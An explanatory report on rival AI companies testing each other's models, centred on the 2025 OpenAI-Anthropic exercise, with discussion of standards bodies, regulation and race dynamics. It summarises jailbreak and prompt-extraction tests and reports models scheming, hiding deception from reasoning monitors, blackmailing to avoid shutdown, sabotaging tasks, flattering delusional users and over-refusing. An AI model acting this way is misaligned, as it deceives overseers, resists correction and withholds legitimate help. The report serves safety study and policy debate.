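# Safety testing between rival AI companies: whether it raises standards, and how it relates to government regulation

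## Forms of cooperation between rival AI developers, and the rules they face

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Three of them, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, compete for the same customers, investors and researchers, but over the past few years they have also begun to cooperate on safety. They warn each other about threats, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and all three now plan a joint standards body.

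OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working on shared standards while governments are still deciding what to require of them. In the United States, the government has sent conflicting signals. President Donald Trump has dismissed warnings about the risks of AI as "hoaxes", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). In September 2026, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, by 李 for a Chinese financial news site, reported that the White House had told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government took any further part. Yet members of Congress have drafted three serious bills that would let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). People disagree about whether the companies' own rules help legislation, replace it,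 or do much for safety at all.

### What a safety evaluation is

Much of the cooperation concerns safety evaluations, which are structured tests of whether a model can do, or tends to do, something harmful. For example, to test whether a model is able to help a criminal break into a company's computers, testers might build a mock company network with no outside connection, tell the model to break in, and count how often it succeeds in, say, fifty attempts.

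They can't tell from that count whether the model would attack a network without being told to. To test what the model tends to do, they need a different set-up. They might give it a dull job on the same network, such as repairing a faulty program, leave an administrator's password in a file, and watch whether the model uses the password to finish sooner.

The danger a model poses depends on both its tendencies and its abilities, and a model can do well on a test of one and badly on a test of the other. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI agents (models that act on their own over many steps) attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. The economic damage was minimal, but Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a swarm with similar tendencies and greater abilities could have caused a catastrophe.

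Developers run such tests on their own models and report the results in a system card, a document they publish with the model that also describes its known risks. Many also publish a safety framework, which lists the dangers they test for and the steps they will take if a model reaches a set threshold. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. A third-party evaluator is a tester that develops no competing models, such as the research organisation METR or a government institute.

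### How far the cooperation goes

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists ways rivals can work together on safety, including joint testing, reports of accidents and near-misses, pooled computing power, common standards and an agreed pause. These forms of cooperation differ mostly in how much a company gives up by taking part.

Publishing a test tool costs the least. In Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, the company described how to measure three things: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and where a developer's computing power goes. Anthropic added its own figures. A rival can take up these measures without so much as a phone call, or ignore them. (They track the pace of development and not the danger of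 a particular model, so they are a near relative of a safety evaluation rather than a specimen of one.)

Sharing information on threats is harder, because a company that describes a new way around its safeguards reveals a weakness to a competitor. The main channel for this is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft set it up (李), and it opened in July 2023. In June testimony to a congressional subcommittee, the Forum's executive director, Meserole (2026), listed its members as those four companies plus Amazon and Meta.

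The Forum had a mandate from the beginning to build a trusted route for safety information between companies and governments. The members' experts and lawyers then spent about a year working out what rivals could tell each other, and every member firm signed the resulting agreement in March 2025, according to Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. It is voluntary. It covers three kinds of information, which the Forum describes in Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*:

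- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and data poisoning, where someone plants harmful material in what a model learns from;
- threats, meaning who is trying to break into or manipulate a model, and by what route;
- "capabilities of concern", such as evidence that a model could help make a biological weapon, carry out a cyberattack or operate without human direction.

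Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that by February 2026 the members had exchanged information of all these kinds, including whole collections of jailbreaks. The Forum had also used the agreement to produce evaluation datasets and guidance on prompts that could serve either legitimate or harmful work in biology and computer security. It planned to try sharing with companies outside its membership. This is the Forum's account of its own work, and it includes no count of the items shared and no case in which one company's warning led another to fix a model. A few months earlier, Felstead had remarked that few details of the mechanism were public. It seems safe to believe that the exchange takes place, but outsiders can't tell how much good it does.

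In mutual testing, two rival developers each run their own safety evaluations on the other's models. This is a deeper form of cooperation, since each company has to let a competitor probe its product. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models this way in 2025. Felstead finds mutual testing attractive because every developer has blind spots, so its tests may miss problems that another developer's tests catch.

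Testing a rival's AI requires access that the rival may be reluctant to give, as a recent case with a neutral tester suggests. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's staff examined confidential evidence on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster. A rival tester would be one of the developers Anthropic wanted to keep that evidence from.

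Companies that adopt common standards commit to future conduct as well as sharing the information they have now. In November 2025, Rediff (2025) quoted OpenAI's view that frontier developers should agree on shared safety principles and on standards for evaluations of AI control (roughly, whether people can keep a model in check even if it misbehaves). The Forum's guidance documents are a modest start. The most ambitious example is the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch by early 2027.

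Agreed limits on development would be the most far-reaching form of cooperation, because companies would give up speed, which they compete on. No such agreement exists yet, only a proposal and a reply to it. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) may become relative to people. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already suggested pretraining loss as a yardstick and published OpenAI's own record on it. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training.

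Four days later Anthropic's chief science officer answered with Anthropic's record. Companies rarely release such data, so the exchange was a small act of cooperation. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, also warned that basing a limit on loss has drawbacks. Loss does not reflect the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving science problems. A company could presumably keep making its models more capable while staying within a limit on loss.

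In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's post, Downes (2026) objected more bluntly that evolving limits are not limits. That seems too hasty, because a limit that moves only once safeguards are in place does constrain a company, provided that someone other than the company decides when they are in place.

Limits that companies agree on together also differ from limits that one company sets for itself. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reported that Anthropic has put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. That delay slows only Anthropic, and its competitors are free to use the time.

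### From promise to law

Any of these arrangements can be more or less binding. The least binding form is a voluntary commitment, a public promise that no law requires a company to make or keep. A company that breaks one risks little beyond its reputation. A recent voluntary commitment is the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for responsible development that a British-based non-profit drafted after a meeting with King Charles III. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia among the signatories.

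Under self-regulation, an industry writes rules and applies them to itself without legal compulsion. Under supervised self-regulation, an industry body writes and enforces the rules with powers that government grants and oversees. The usual American example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices brokerage firms under the supervision of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic modeled their planned standards body on FINRA, but the plan described in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) has no government oversight, so it would be self-regulation without supervision.

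The strictest rules are binding laws with penalties. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce the risks and report to the authorities, and developers that don't comply can be fined. Three American bills, none of which Congress has passed, would go further by giving a new regulator in the Commerce Department the power to keep a dangerous model off the market.

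A developer may tell officials about a worrying result voluntarily or because the law requires it. In the May 2026 brief by the Frontier Model Forum (2026), this can be information sharing, where the developer briefs an agency informally and the two agree on what is useful to pass on. Incident reporting, as slides by the Frontier Model Forum define it, typically goes one way, from company to authority, within a fixed time after something has gone wrong. Officials might hear much the same facts either way, but a developer with a legal duty to report could not choose to withhold them.

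One company's voluntary commitment can also be taken up in industry agreements and proposed laws. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic, on its own, to give outside evaluators lasting access much like an employee's, and asked governments to require the same of other companies. The White House accord that AI companies signed later that month encouraged similar steps across the industry. The draft SAFE AI Act, which Hashim and colleagues judge the strongest of the three bills, would place government evaluators inside the companies. The order of events doesn't prove that Anthropic's commitment led to the bill.

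Rival developers may also cooperate on safety testing to keep a stricter law from passing. Voluntary action by companies with this aim is called regulatory pre-emption by industry. In the United States, "pre-emption" also refers to federal law overriding state law, which is a separate subject.

### Two kinds of race

The worry behind the dispute is that competition will cause a race to the bottom, in which each company cuts safety work because it expects its rivals to do so. For example, two developers with equally good models could each spend three more months on testing. Both would prefer that both test, since an accident at either would hurt both. But a company that tests while its rival does not loses three months of sales and perhaps its lead, so if each expects the other to skip the tests, both skip them. Felstead, following earlier work by Amanda Askell and colleagues, treats this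 as a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain from cooperating but each believes it does better by defecting.

Whether mutual testing is enough depends on why companies cut back on safety testing. If each would willingly test as long as the other did, mutual testing may be enough, because it gives them a way to see inside each other's work. But if the lead is worth so much that a company would cut its testing even when it knew its rival was being careful, somebody has to penalize it for doing so.

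In a race to the top, one company's higher safety standard leads its rivals to match or exceed it. The idea is closely tied to Anthropic, and Amodei (2026) explains how it should work in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Companies can adopt published safety methods, and good practices attract good staff. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Amodei reports that after a few such messages, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes create similar pressure.

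A race to the top does not require rivals to agree on anything, so it is not itself a form of cooperation, though the companies' arguments often combine the two. The recruiting story is also weak evidence, because Amodei names neither the practices nor the companies and has an obvious interest in the result. Amodei concedes that the leading company has the most influence on the others but also speeds up the whole field by being ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts the danger of a race to the bottom and points out that Anthropic is winning the commercial race while it prepares to sell shares to the public, which is a reason to ask whether the industry should police itself at all.

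People hold three main positions on cooperation between these companies. The first is that it raises standards, because rivals who test, warn and measure one another find more faults and have less reason to fear that being careful will make them lose the race. The second is that it displaces law, because companies write their own promises and judge whether they have kept them, which gives legislators an excuse to wait and leaves the public with nothing to enforce. The third is that it works if the companies supply the expertise and most of the money, and government supplies the power to make every developer comply.

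## The 2025 exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety evaluations on models the other had already released. Both published their findings on 27 August, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025). The exercise is still the best evidence on how mutual testing works in practice and where it goes wrong, though the models have long been superseded and the results are not a sound basis for choosing a chatbot.

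### The set-up

OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. Both companies also tested their own models for comparison. The work took place in June and July, according to *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, a summary of Anthropic's half of the exercise.

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and the two Claude models are reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. Testers can switch this reasoning off in the Claude models. The other two models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, answer directly.

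OpenAI (2025) accessed the Claude models through a public API, which lets a customer's software send text to a model and receive its replies. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards outside the model because these would have interrupted the tests. The testers could therefore see how the models themselves behaved, but an ordinary user of either company's products would have faced more safeguards.

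Each company used its own tests rather than designing new ones with the other, and OpenAI adjusted its tests as little as it could. Both wanted to know what the models tend to do, not how often harm would follow in the real world. In a passage that VentureBeat quoted, Anthropic wrote that it was looking for the most concerning things a model might try if it had the chance, regardless of how likely that chance was. Anthropic's reason for involving a second company was that no single team can explore all the useful ways to design test scenarios, which is close to Felstead's point about blind spots.

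### Conflicting instructions, jailbreaks and scheming

OpenAI's first group of tests examined how models handle conflicting instructions. A business that builds a product on a model gives it standing instructions in a system message, which the product's users don't see, and the model is supposed to put those ahead of anything a user types. In two of the tests, OpenAI placed a secret in the system message and measured how often the model kept it when simulated users tried to extract it. When the secret was a password, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored a perfect 1.000. When it was a phrase, which was harder, the Claude models matched o3 and o4-mini or did slightly better.

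In another test, simulated users spent several turns trying to get the model to depart from its system message. The Claude models again did best, slightly ahead of o3 and well ahead of the others. But they had an obvious advantage, because OpenAI had created the test by having people hunt for weaknesses in particular OpenAI models, and then replayed the same conversations to Claude. Claude's lead may still be real (OpenAI thought it fitted the results on keeping secrets), but the size of the lead means little.

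Some of the responses that failed this test were good behavior. In one conversation, the system message told the model to speak only in poems, and the simulated user then described a friend having what looked like a severe allergic reaction. Every model stopped writing in verse and gave plain medical advice. Under the test's scoring, this was a failure to follow the system message, but OpenAI's staff considered it a success when they read the conversations.

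OpenAI tested resistance to jailbreaks with 60 requests that its policies prohibit. It put each request to the models in roughly 20 variations, and an automatic grader scored how harmful the answers were. The main measure counted only the most harmful tenth of the attempts, so that many easy refusals couldn't offset a few terrible answers. The four reasoning models generally resisted well, though each failed at least a few times. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were clearly weaker.

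The Claude models' safeguards scored slightly below those of o3 and o4-mini, but after reviewing a large selection of the errors by hand, OpenAI's staff concluded that most of the gap came from the grader. It recognized blunt refusals but often marked a model down for steering the conversation somewhere harmless instead. This affected every model, and the Claude models most. The staff also found a different kind of error, in which the Claude models had resisted a request only because they hadn't understood it.

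OpenAI deserves credit for publishing a correction that helped its rival. That correction depended heavily on someone reading the answers. A test that works tolerably well on the tester's own models can give wrong results on a competitor's, simply because the competitor's models were trained to decline in a different style.

OpenAI also ran a milder jailbreak test, in which the model played a math tutor who was supposed to guide a student without giving away the answer. o3 and o4-mini did very well. So did Sonnet 4 with reasoning switched off, which beat Opus 4 with reasoning switched on by a wide margin, although reasoning had helped on most of the other tests. The comparison between companies was also awkward because OpenAI's models accept a separate "developer message" that Claude has no equivalent for. With the tutoring rules placed there, o3 scored above 0.98 and GPT-4.1 above 0.75.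 OpenAI left those scores out of the comparison, which was fairer to Claude but meant comparing its own models in a weaker configuration than a customer might use.

The last group of tests dealt with scheming, which OpenAI defines as lying, deliberately doing badly on a test, or meeting an objective in a way that defeats the user's purpose. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had built 13 artificial situations that give an agent a reason to misbehave. In one, the agent gets access to a powerful tool only after promising a supervisor not to use it, then finds that using it would lead to a much better outcome. In another, the agent gets an impossible programming task, and the testers check whether it claims to have finished. OpenAI ran each situation 100 times and averaged the rates of scheming.

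Sonnet 4 and o3 had the lowest scheming rates. Opus 4 with reasoning switched on and o4-mini did worse, so each company had a model near the top and a model near the bottom, and there was almost no difference between the companies overall. The rates are averages over 13 situations. A model that schemes every time in one situation and never in the other twelve averages about 8%, the same as a model that schemes 8% of the time in all of them, though the two would need quite different repairs. OpenAI therefore also counted the situations in which each model's rate was zero, below 5% and below 50%.

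Arguably, OpenAI's most useful finding about Claude in this exercise was that Opus 4's reasoning revealed deception less plainly than o3's. When o3 was about to lie, it usually stated this in its chain of thought. Opus 4 tended to avoid words connected with lying while doing much the same thing. In one run, it planned to present an unauthorized change as a misunderstanding. A developer that relies on reading a model's reasoning to catch misconduct would find Opus 4 harder to monitor, even if both models misbehaved equally often.

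### Declining to answer or answering wrongly

The tests of factual accuracy show best why a single ranking of the six models would be misleading. A model hallucinates when it states something false as fact. OpenAI measured this in two ways, both without letting the models look anything up.

In the first test, models answered questions about real people, such as requests for a birth date or a short biography. The questions were built from the public database Wikidata, and one wrong detail made the whole answer count as a hallucination. The second test, SimpleQA, consists of short questions with a single correct answer, which its designers chose because they were hard for ChatGPT. The model can answer correctly, answer incorrectly or decline, and OpenAI considers declining better than answering incorrectly.

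The Claude models declined to answer as much as 70% of the time. On the questions about people, they declined almost ten times as often as o3 and o4-mini. As a result, the Claude models had extremely low hallucination rates, while o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers but also more false ones. When OpenAI asked for a short biography of the sculptor Sarah Fisher Ames, Opus 4 replied that it had no reliable information about her, and o3 wrote three paragraphs that OpenAI presents as correct. But when OpenAI asked how certain allegations had affected a dead poet's career, o3 accepted the premise, although there had been no such allegations. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 corrected the premise, and the Claude models declined to answer.

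In OpenAI's tests on SimpleQA questions about music, Opus 4 declined to answer 62% of the questions and Sonnet 4 declined 81%. When they did answer, Opus 4 was right half the time and Sonnet 4 a quarter of the time. Out of 100 music questions, Opus 4 would therefore give about 19 right answers and 19 wrong ones, and Sonnet 4 about 5 right and 14 wrong. Sonnet 4 looks more reliable on a chart of hallucination rates, even though it gave far fewer correct answers.

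Across SimpleQA as a whole, OpenAI's models nearly always tried to answer. The ratio of right to wrong answers was about the same for o3 as for the two Claude models, so o3 produced more of each. To see how this affects a ranking, suppose two models are each right on half of the questions they attempt, but one attempts 30 questions out of 100 and the other attempts all 100. A right answer earns one point, declining earns nothing, and a wrong answer carries a penalty.

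| Imaginary model | Declined | Right | Wrong | Score if an error costs half a point | Score if an error costs two points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 70 | 15 | 15 | 7.5 | −15 |
| Bold | 0 | 50 | 50 | 25 | −50 |

The bold model scores higher than the cautious one when the penalty for an error is less than one point and lower when it is more, though the two models are equally accurate. At exactly one point, they tie at zero. In general, a model that is right on a fraction *p* of its attempts gains from answering only if the penalty is less than *p*/(1 − *p*) points. On music questions, that limit is one point for Opus 4 and a third of a point for Sonnet 4, so it made sense for Sonnet 4 to decline to answer. No test can determine the right penalty, because it depends on the user. Someone playing a trivia game may welcome a guess that a lawyer checking a citation would not.

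The other results make it even harder to rank the models overall. GPT-4o did best on the questions about people but was one of the two weakest models at resisting jailbreaks. When the models could browse the web, all of them did extremely well on both tests, so the differences appeared only without browsing, a condition OpenAI had set up to provoke mistakes.

Anthropic tested whether models refused requests they should have accepted. It found the highest rate in o3, at about 4% in some extreme scenarios, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4. In OpenAI's tests, Claude was the model that refused too much. Both findings can be true, because OpenAI's concerns facts the model is unsure of and Anthropic's concerns requests that look improper. Each report therefore covers only one of these kinds of refusal.

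### Anthropic's tests

Anthropic focused less on accuracy than on how models behave in long, strange conversations. According to *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Anthropic used Claude-based agents to hold thousands of simulated conversations with the models. An investigating agent also carried out 50 open-ended audits of each model, each about 100 turns long, and Anthropic's staff wrote fictional scenarios in which a model might choose to do harm.

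The models differed most on misuse, or whether they would help a simulated user who plainly intended harm. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more willing to help than o3 or either Claude model. They gave detailed help with making drugs, developing biological weapons and planning terrorist attacks, often after little more than a simple request. Sonnet 4 was about as cautious as o3. Opus 4 resisted more than GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini did, but it sometimes helped.

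All the models showed some sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. In the worst cases, a model talking with a simulated user who held delusional or paranoid beliefs pushed back at first but later began to agree. This happened most with Anthropic's Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. A short test would probably have missed it, because the test would have ended while the model was still disagreeing.

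To test whistleblowing, Anthropic gave the models broad freedom to act inside a fictional organization, let them discover large-scale crime there, and checked whether they reported it to outsiders on their own initiative. All of them occasionally did, Opus 4 slightly more often than the others. It isn't obvious whether more frequent reporting is better or worse. Reporting a real crime may do good, but a model that misreads the evidence and contacts the police seriously harms innocent people, and a count of reports doesn't distinguish between these cases.

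In the self-preservation tests, models faced being shut down or replaced. Every model from both companies would attempt blackmail to keep operating if it had a strong motive and a clear opportunity.

In a set of sabotage tests called SHADE-Arena, the Claude models succeeded more often than OpenAI's at subtle sabotage. Anthropic put this down mostly to their being better at long tasks of any kind. Once it allowed for general ability, o4-mini looked relatively effective. (VentureBeat reported that both companies used SHADE-Arena, but OpenAI's published account of its own tests has four groups, and this is not among them.)

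Overall, Anthropic judged o3 better aligned than its own Opus 4 on most of what it measured, but found the other three OpenAI models more worrying than Claude. It wrote that it was not acutely worried about high-stakes sabotage or loss of control from any of the models, but was somewhat concerned about misuse and sycophancy with all of them except o3. Both companies published results in which the other's product beat their own, which makes the exercise hard to dismiss as advertising, although OpenAI's report said more than once that its newest model was much better.

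### Limits that the companies admitted

OpenAI warned against treating the results as an exact comparison, because each company knew its own models far better than the other's and had different access to them. A developer knows details that can affect results, such as which settings get the best out of its model and which message format the model expects. In one of OpenAI's tests, a system message didn't quite fit the way Claude models mark the boundaries between speakers' turns. OpenAI reported this mismatch but may have missed others.

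Anthropic also had technical problems testing OpenAI's models. Most of its tests gave the models their tools through plain text, which OpenAI advises developers not to do, and this may have held back o3 and o4-mini. Some tests required the tester to write the opening words of the model's reply, which OpenAI's API does not let outsiders do. Anthropic also left out o3-pro, a stronger version of o3 that millions of people could buy, because it was "not compatible with the API that our tooling best supports," as VentureBeat quotes the company.

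Each company also picked its own tests. OpenAI had developed almost all of its scheming scenarios by looking for failures in its own smaller reasoning models, so they may have been poor at finding failures specific to Claude. Anthropic relied heavily on Claude to summarize and score the conversations, including those testing Claude itself. A Claude model might favor answers that resemble its own, or might be especially good at spotting Claude's faults. These distortions skew the results in different directions and nobody has measured them, so they may not cancel out.

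Both companies used artificial scenarios, and Opus 4 and o3 each sometimes wrote in their reasoning that the situation looked like a test. OpenAI conceded that this makes the results harder to interpret, because a model may behave better when it identifies a situation as a possible test. Testing by a rival does not fix this problem, but a second set of scenarios makes it less likely that a model has learned to recognize them all.

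Every model tested was already on the market, which is the exercise's most important limitation for the argument over regulation. Neither company could have used the other's findings to hold back a launch. At best, it could fix a model already in use or improve the next one.

### Changes that followed

OpenAI released GPT-5 in early August, after the tests and before the reports, and announced substantial improvements in sycophancy, hallucination and resistance to misuse. The exercise probably had little to do with these improvements, even though Anthropic had found faults in OpenAI's models on two of the three. OpenAI credited the progress on misuse partly to a new training method called Safe Completions, and said it was already making a major effort to reduce sycophancy. GPT-5 came out within weeks of the tests, so it must have been largely finished when Anthropic ran them. Anthropic also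 hadn't checked the improvements, because GPT-5 wasn't part of the exercise.

The changes that OpenAI did tie to the exercise are modest. It re-examined some of its own evaluations. It also saw how its models behaved in unfamiliar areas, since Anthropic's tests covered whistleblowing, spirituality and what Anthropic called bizarre behavior. OpenAI found the tests fairly easy to run but concluded that common tooling would make another round easier, and suggested that independent evaluators such as the American and British government institutes could help with that. Anthropic released evaluation materials for people outside the two companies to use.

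OpenAI said that Anthropic's findings largely matched its existing priorities and confirmed what it had seen in its own tests. It named no model that it altered, launch that it delayed or policy that it rewrote because of the findings, though companies make plenty of changes that they never announce. The confirmation has some value because a company has a motive to judge its own models generously, and Anthropic had no such motive with o3. Still, confirming a company's own results is a smaller achievement than finding a problem that the company then fixes.

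### The access dispute and the talks of 2026

Shortly after the tests, and before the two reports came out, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's commercial access to Claude. The two companies had disagreed over the terms of use, according to Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*, and both say the withdrawal was unrelated to the joint test. SQ Magazine reported that Anthropic did allow limited access for benchmarking and safety review.

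Even if the two events were unrelated, the dispute shows how fragile this kind of testing is, because a tester that works through an API depends on an account that the other company can close. The exception for safety work also requires somebody to decide what counts as safety work. That is difficult because an engineer who runs a few hundred hard tasks on a rival's model learns from the same answers where the model is dangerous and where it performs well.

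OpenAI called the exercise a pilot and wrote that it was critical for AI companies to keep holding each other accountable. Neither company seems to have published a second round since, with each other or with Google. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* published case studies in which models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels used in monitoring AI, and coached whistleblowers. There is no sign that the other developers tested Anthropic's models in return. A company can test a rival's product without the rival's cooperation if it can buy the product and the rival's terms allow testing.

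The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*, published in September 2026, reported that the companies and their lawyers had discussed a legally binding agreement earlier that year. Under it, they would run a series of tests on each other's models, looking for vulnerabilities and possible dangers. According to a summary on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, each company would get API access to the models the other was already selling, but not to unreleased ones. Each guaranteed that it would not retain the other's data during the testing.

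The promise about data addresses a commercial fear of distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anyone who can send a model thousands of questions can collect those outputs, but a tester that keeps nothing can't train on them later. Testers also need records, however. In 2025 OpenAI discovered its grader's mistakes by rereading Claude's answers, and printed some of them so that readers could judge for themselves. If "data" in the agreement included a model's answers, the testers would have had to finish such checks before deleting anything, and outsiders would have had to take more on trust. It isn't clear from the reported terms what "data" covered.

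The companies apparently never signed the deal. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, reported that it reached formal contracts before the companies abandoned it "for unknown reasons". However, Ehsan relied on a podcast's summary of other coverage, and 华尔街见闻 had described the talks as still going on. OpenAI did say in mid-September that it was working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

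Ehsan offers two explanations for why such a deal might fail. One is that a company would be revealing its model's abilities and weak points to its strongest competitor. This is less persuasive than it seems, because the proposed agreement covered only models already on sale, through the same kind of connection customers use. A determined rival could already learn much of this information if it was willing to risk losing its account.

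The other explanation is legal liability. Elon Musk, who proposed something similar at a conference, said that if a company released a model after a rival had raised a red flag, "the liability in that case would be enormous". Ehsan infers that a company which joins a testing scheme creates a written record that could be used against it in court, a risk that companies avoid by staying out, and that the scheme therefore almost certainly can't remain voluntary. This is a good argument against tests before release, but it applies less well to the agreement discussed here, in which any warning would have come after launch. Still, a company that kept selling a model after such a warning might have to defend that decision to a jury, and its lawyers almost certainly knew this.

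## The case that shared testing raises safety standards

The best-known version of this case comes from Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI at the end of 2020. Dario Amodei writes that they wanted to show that a company could build AI carefully and still succeed commercially, so that AI companies would compete on safety. In a 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Dario Amodei*), he called this race to the top Anthropic's "theory of change" and added, "It's not about being the good guy." The aim is to give every company an incentive to behave well, including those that otherwise wouldn't.

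Amodei's main example was interpretability, research that tries to work out what is going on inside a model. Anthropic put one of its first teams on it and published the results, although the work had no commercial use for years. Other companies then started doing it too, some because they found the research inspiring, Amodei said, and others because they worried about looking less responsible than Anthropic. Once they had caught up, Anthropic no longer stood out to recruits who cared about interpretability, so it had to find another way to stand out. Amodei hopes that repeating this will "bid up the importance of doing the right thing".

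This is a clever argument because it works even if the followers are cynical. The example is less convincing because at least two of the rivals already knew about interpretability. Chris Olah, who led the work, had studied the same questions at Google and OpenAI before Anthropic existed.

Anthropic has also set examples that cost it sales. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it held back its Mythos model for four months and turned away firms under Chinese control. In 2025 Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had delayed the first version of Claude by roughly six months because it didn't want to start a race (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). OpenAI then released ChatGPT, and the race started anyway. Giving up sales is good evidence that a company is sincere, but its rivals may simply take the customers.

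### How mutual testing could help

Mutual testing gives each company evidence about the other, as well as setting an example. The reasons OpenAI and Anthropic gave for trying it in 2025 rely on four different mechanisms.

The simplest benefit is finding faults that a company's own tests miss, as OpenAI hoped the exercise would. Suppose that each company's tests catch 70% of a model's serious faults. If the two sets of tests miss faults independently, together they catch 91%, because the second set catches 70% of the 30% that the first missed. If both miss exactly the same faults, the second set adds nothing. The actual overlap is presumably somewhere in between, since the two companies' researchers read the same papers and often used to be colleagues.

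Mutual testing could also let customers and recruits compare companies on safety and reward the safer ones. People usually can't tell how safe an AI system is, just as airline passengers can't inspect the software that flies the plane. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, make this comparison in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They argue that buyers who can't judge safety can't pay more for a safer system or put pressure on a careless company. Developers' own test results don't help much if each developer uses different tests.

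The 2025 exercise produced one useful comparison, of how often the models declined to answer. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, responded that the right balance was probably in the middle, with OpenAI's models declining more often and Anthropic's less (Zeff, 2025, *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*). It is unusual for a company's founder to volunteer that a rival's product is partly right. But the results were too inexact for customers to use in choosing a model.

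A third benefit is that good testing methods spread easily. A test for deception may take specialists a year to invent but only an afternoon to run on another model. Anthropic hoped the exercise would help "establish production-ready best practices", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*. Anthropic also shares methods outside any testing agreement. According to Fortune (2025), these include its interpretability research and constitutional AI, in which a developer trains a model to follow a written set of principles.

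Finally, a company that can test its rival's models may come to trust that the rival isn't cutting corners. Nicholas Carlini, a safety researcher at Anthropic, told Zeff that the company wanted such collaboration to happen more regularly. Regular testing matters because a company deciding how carefully to test its next model needs to know about its rival's next model too. Even regular testing gives only indirect evidence, since a model's good behavior suggests that its developer was careful but doesn't show how many weeks the developer spent on safety or what it skipped.

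### A game with two companies

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to support an international framework for slowing AI development. They wrote that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared their situation to the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. Safety testing can also be a prisoner's dilemma.

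Suppose two companies each decide whether to test a new model thoroughly or skip the tests. If both test, each gets a payoff of 5. If both skip, each gets 3, because accidents hurt them both. If only one skips, it gets 6 for reaching the market first, and the company that tested gets 2.

Each company does better by skipping safety testing, whatever the other does. Skipping gets it 6 instead of 5 if its rival tests, and 3 instead of 2 if its rival skips. So both skip and get 3, though each would get 5 if both tested. Trust doesn't help, because a company that is certain its rival will test still gains 1 by skipping.

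Now suppose that a company that tests also publishes a comparison with its rival, and that if the rival skipped testing, the bad publicity lowers its payoff by 2. Alternatively, suppose that a government fines every company that skips testing, and that the fine also lowers the company's payoff by 2. The table gives one company's payoff in each case.

| What the two companies do | No penalty | Publicity costs a lone skipper 2 | A fine costs every skipper 2 |
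|---|---|---|---|
| Both test | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| It skips and the rival tests | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| It tests and the rival skips | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Both skip | 3 | 3 | 1 |

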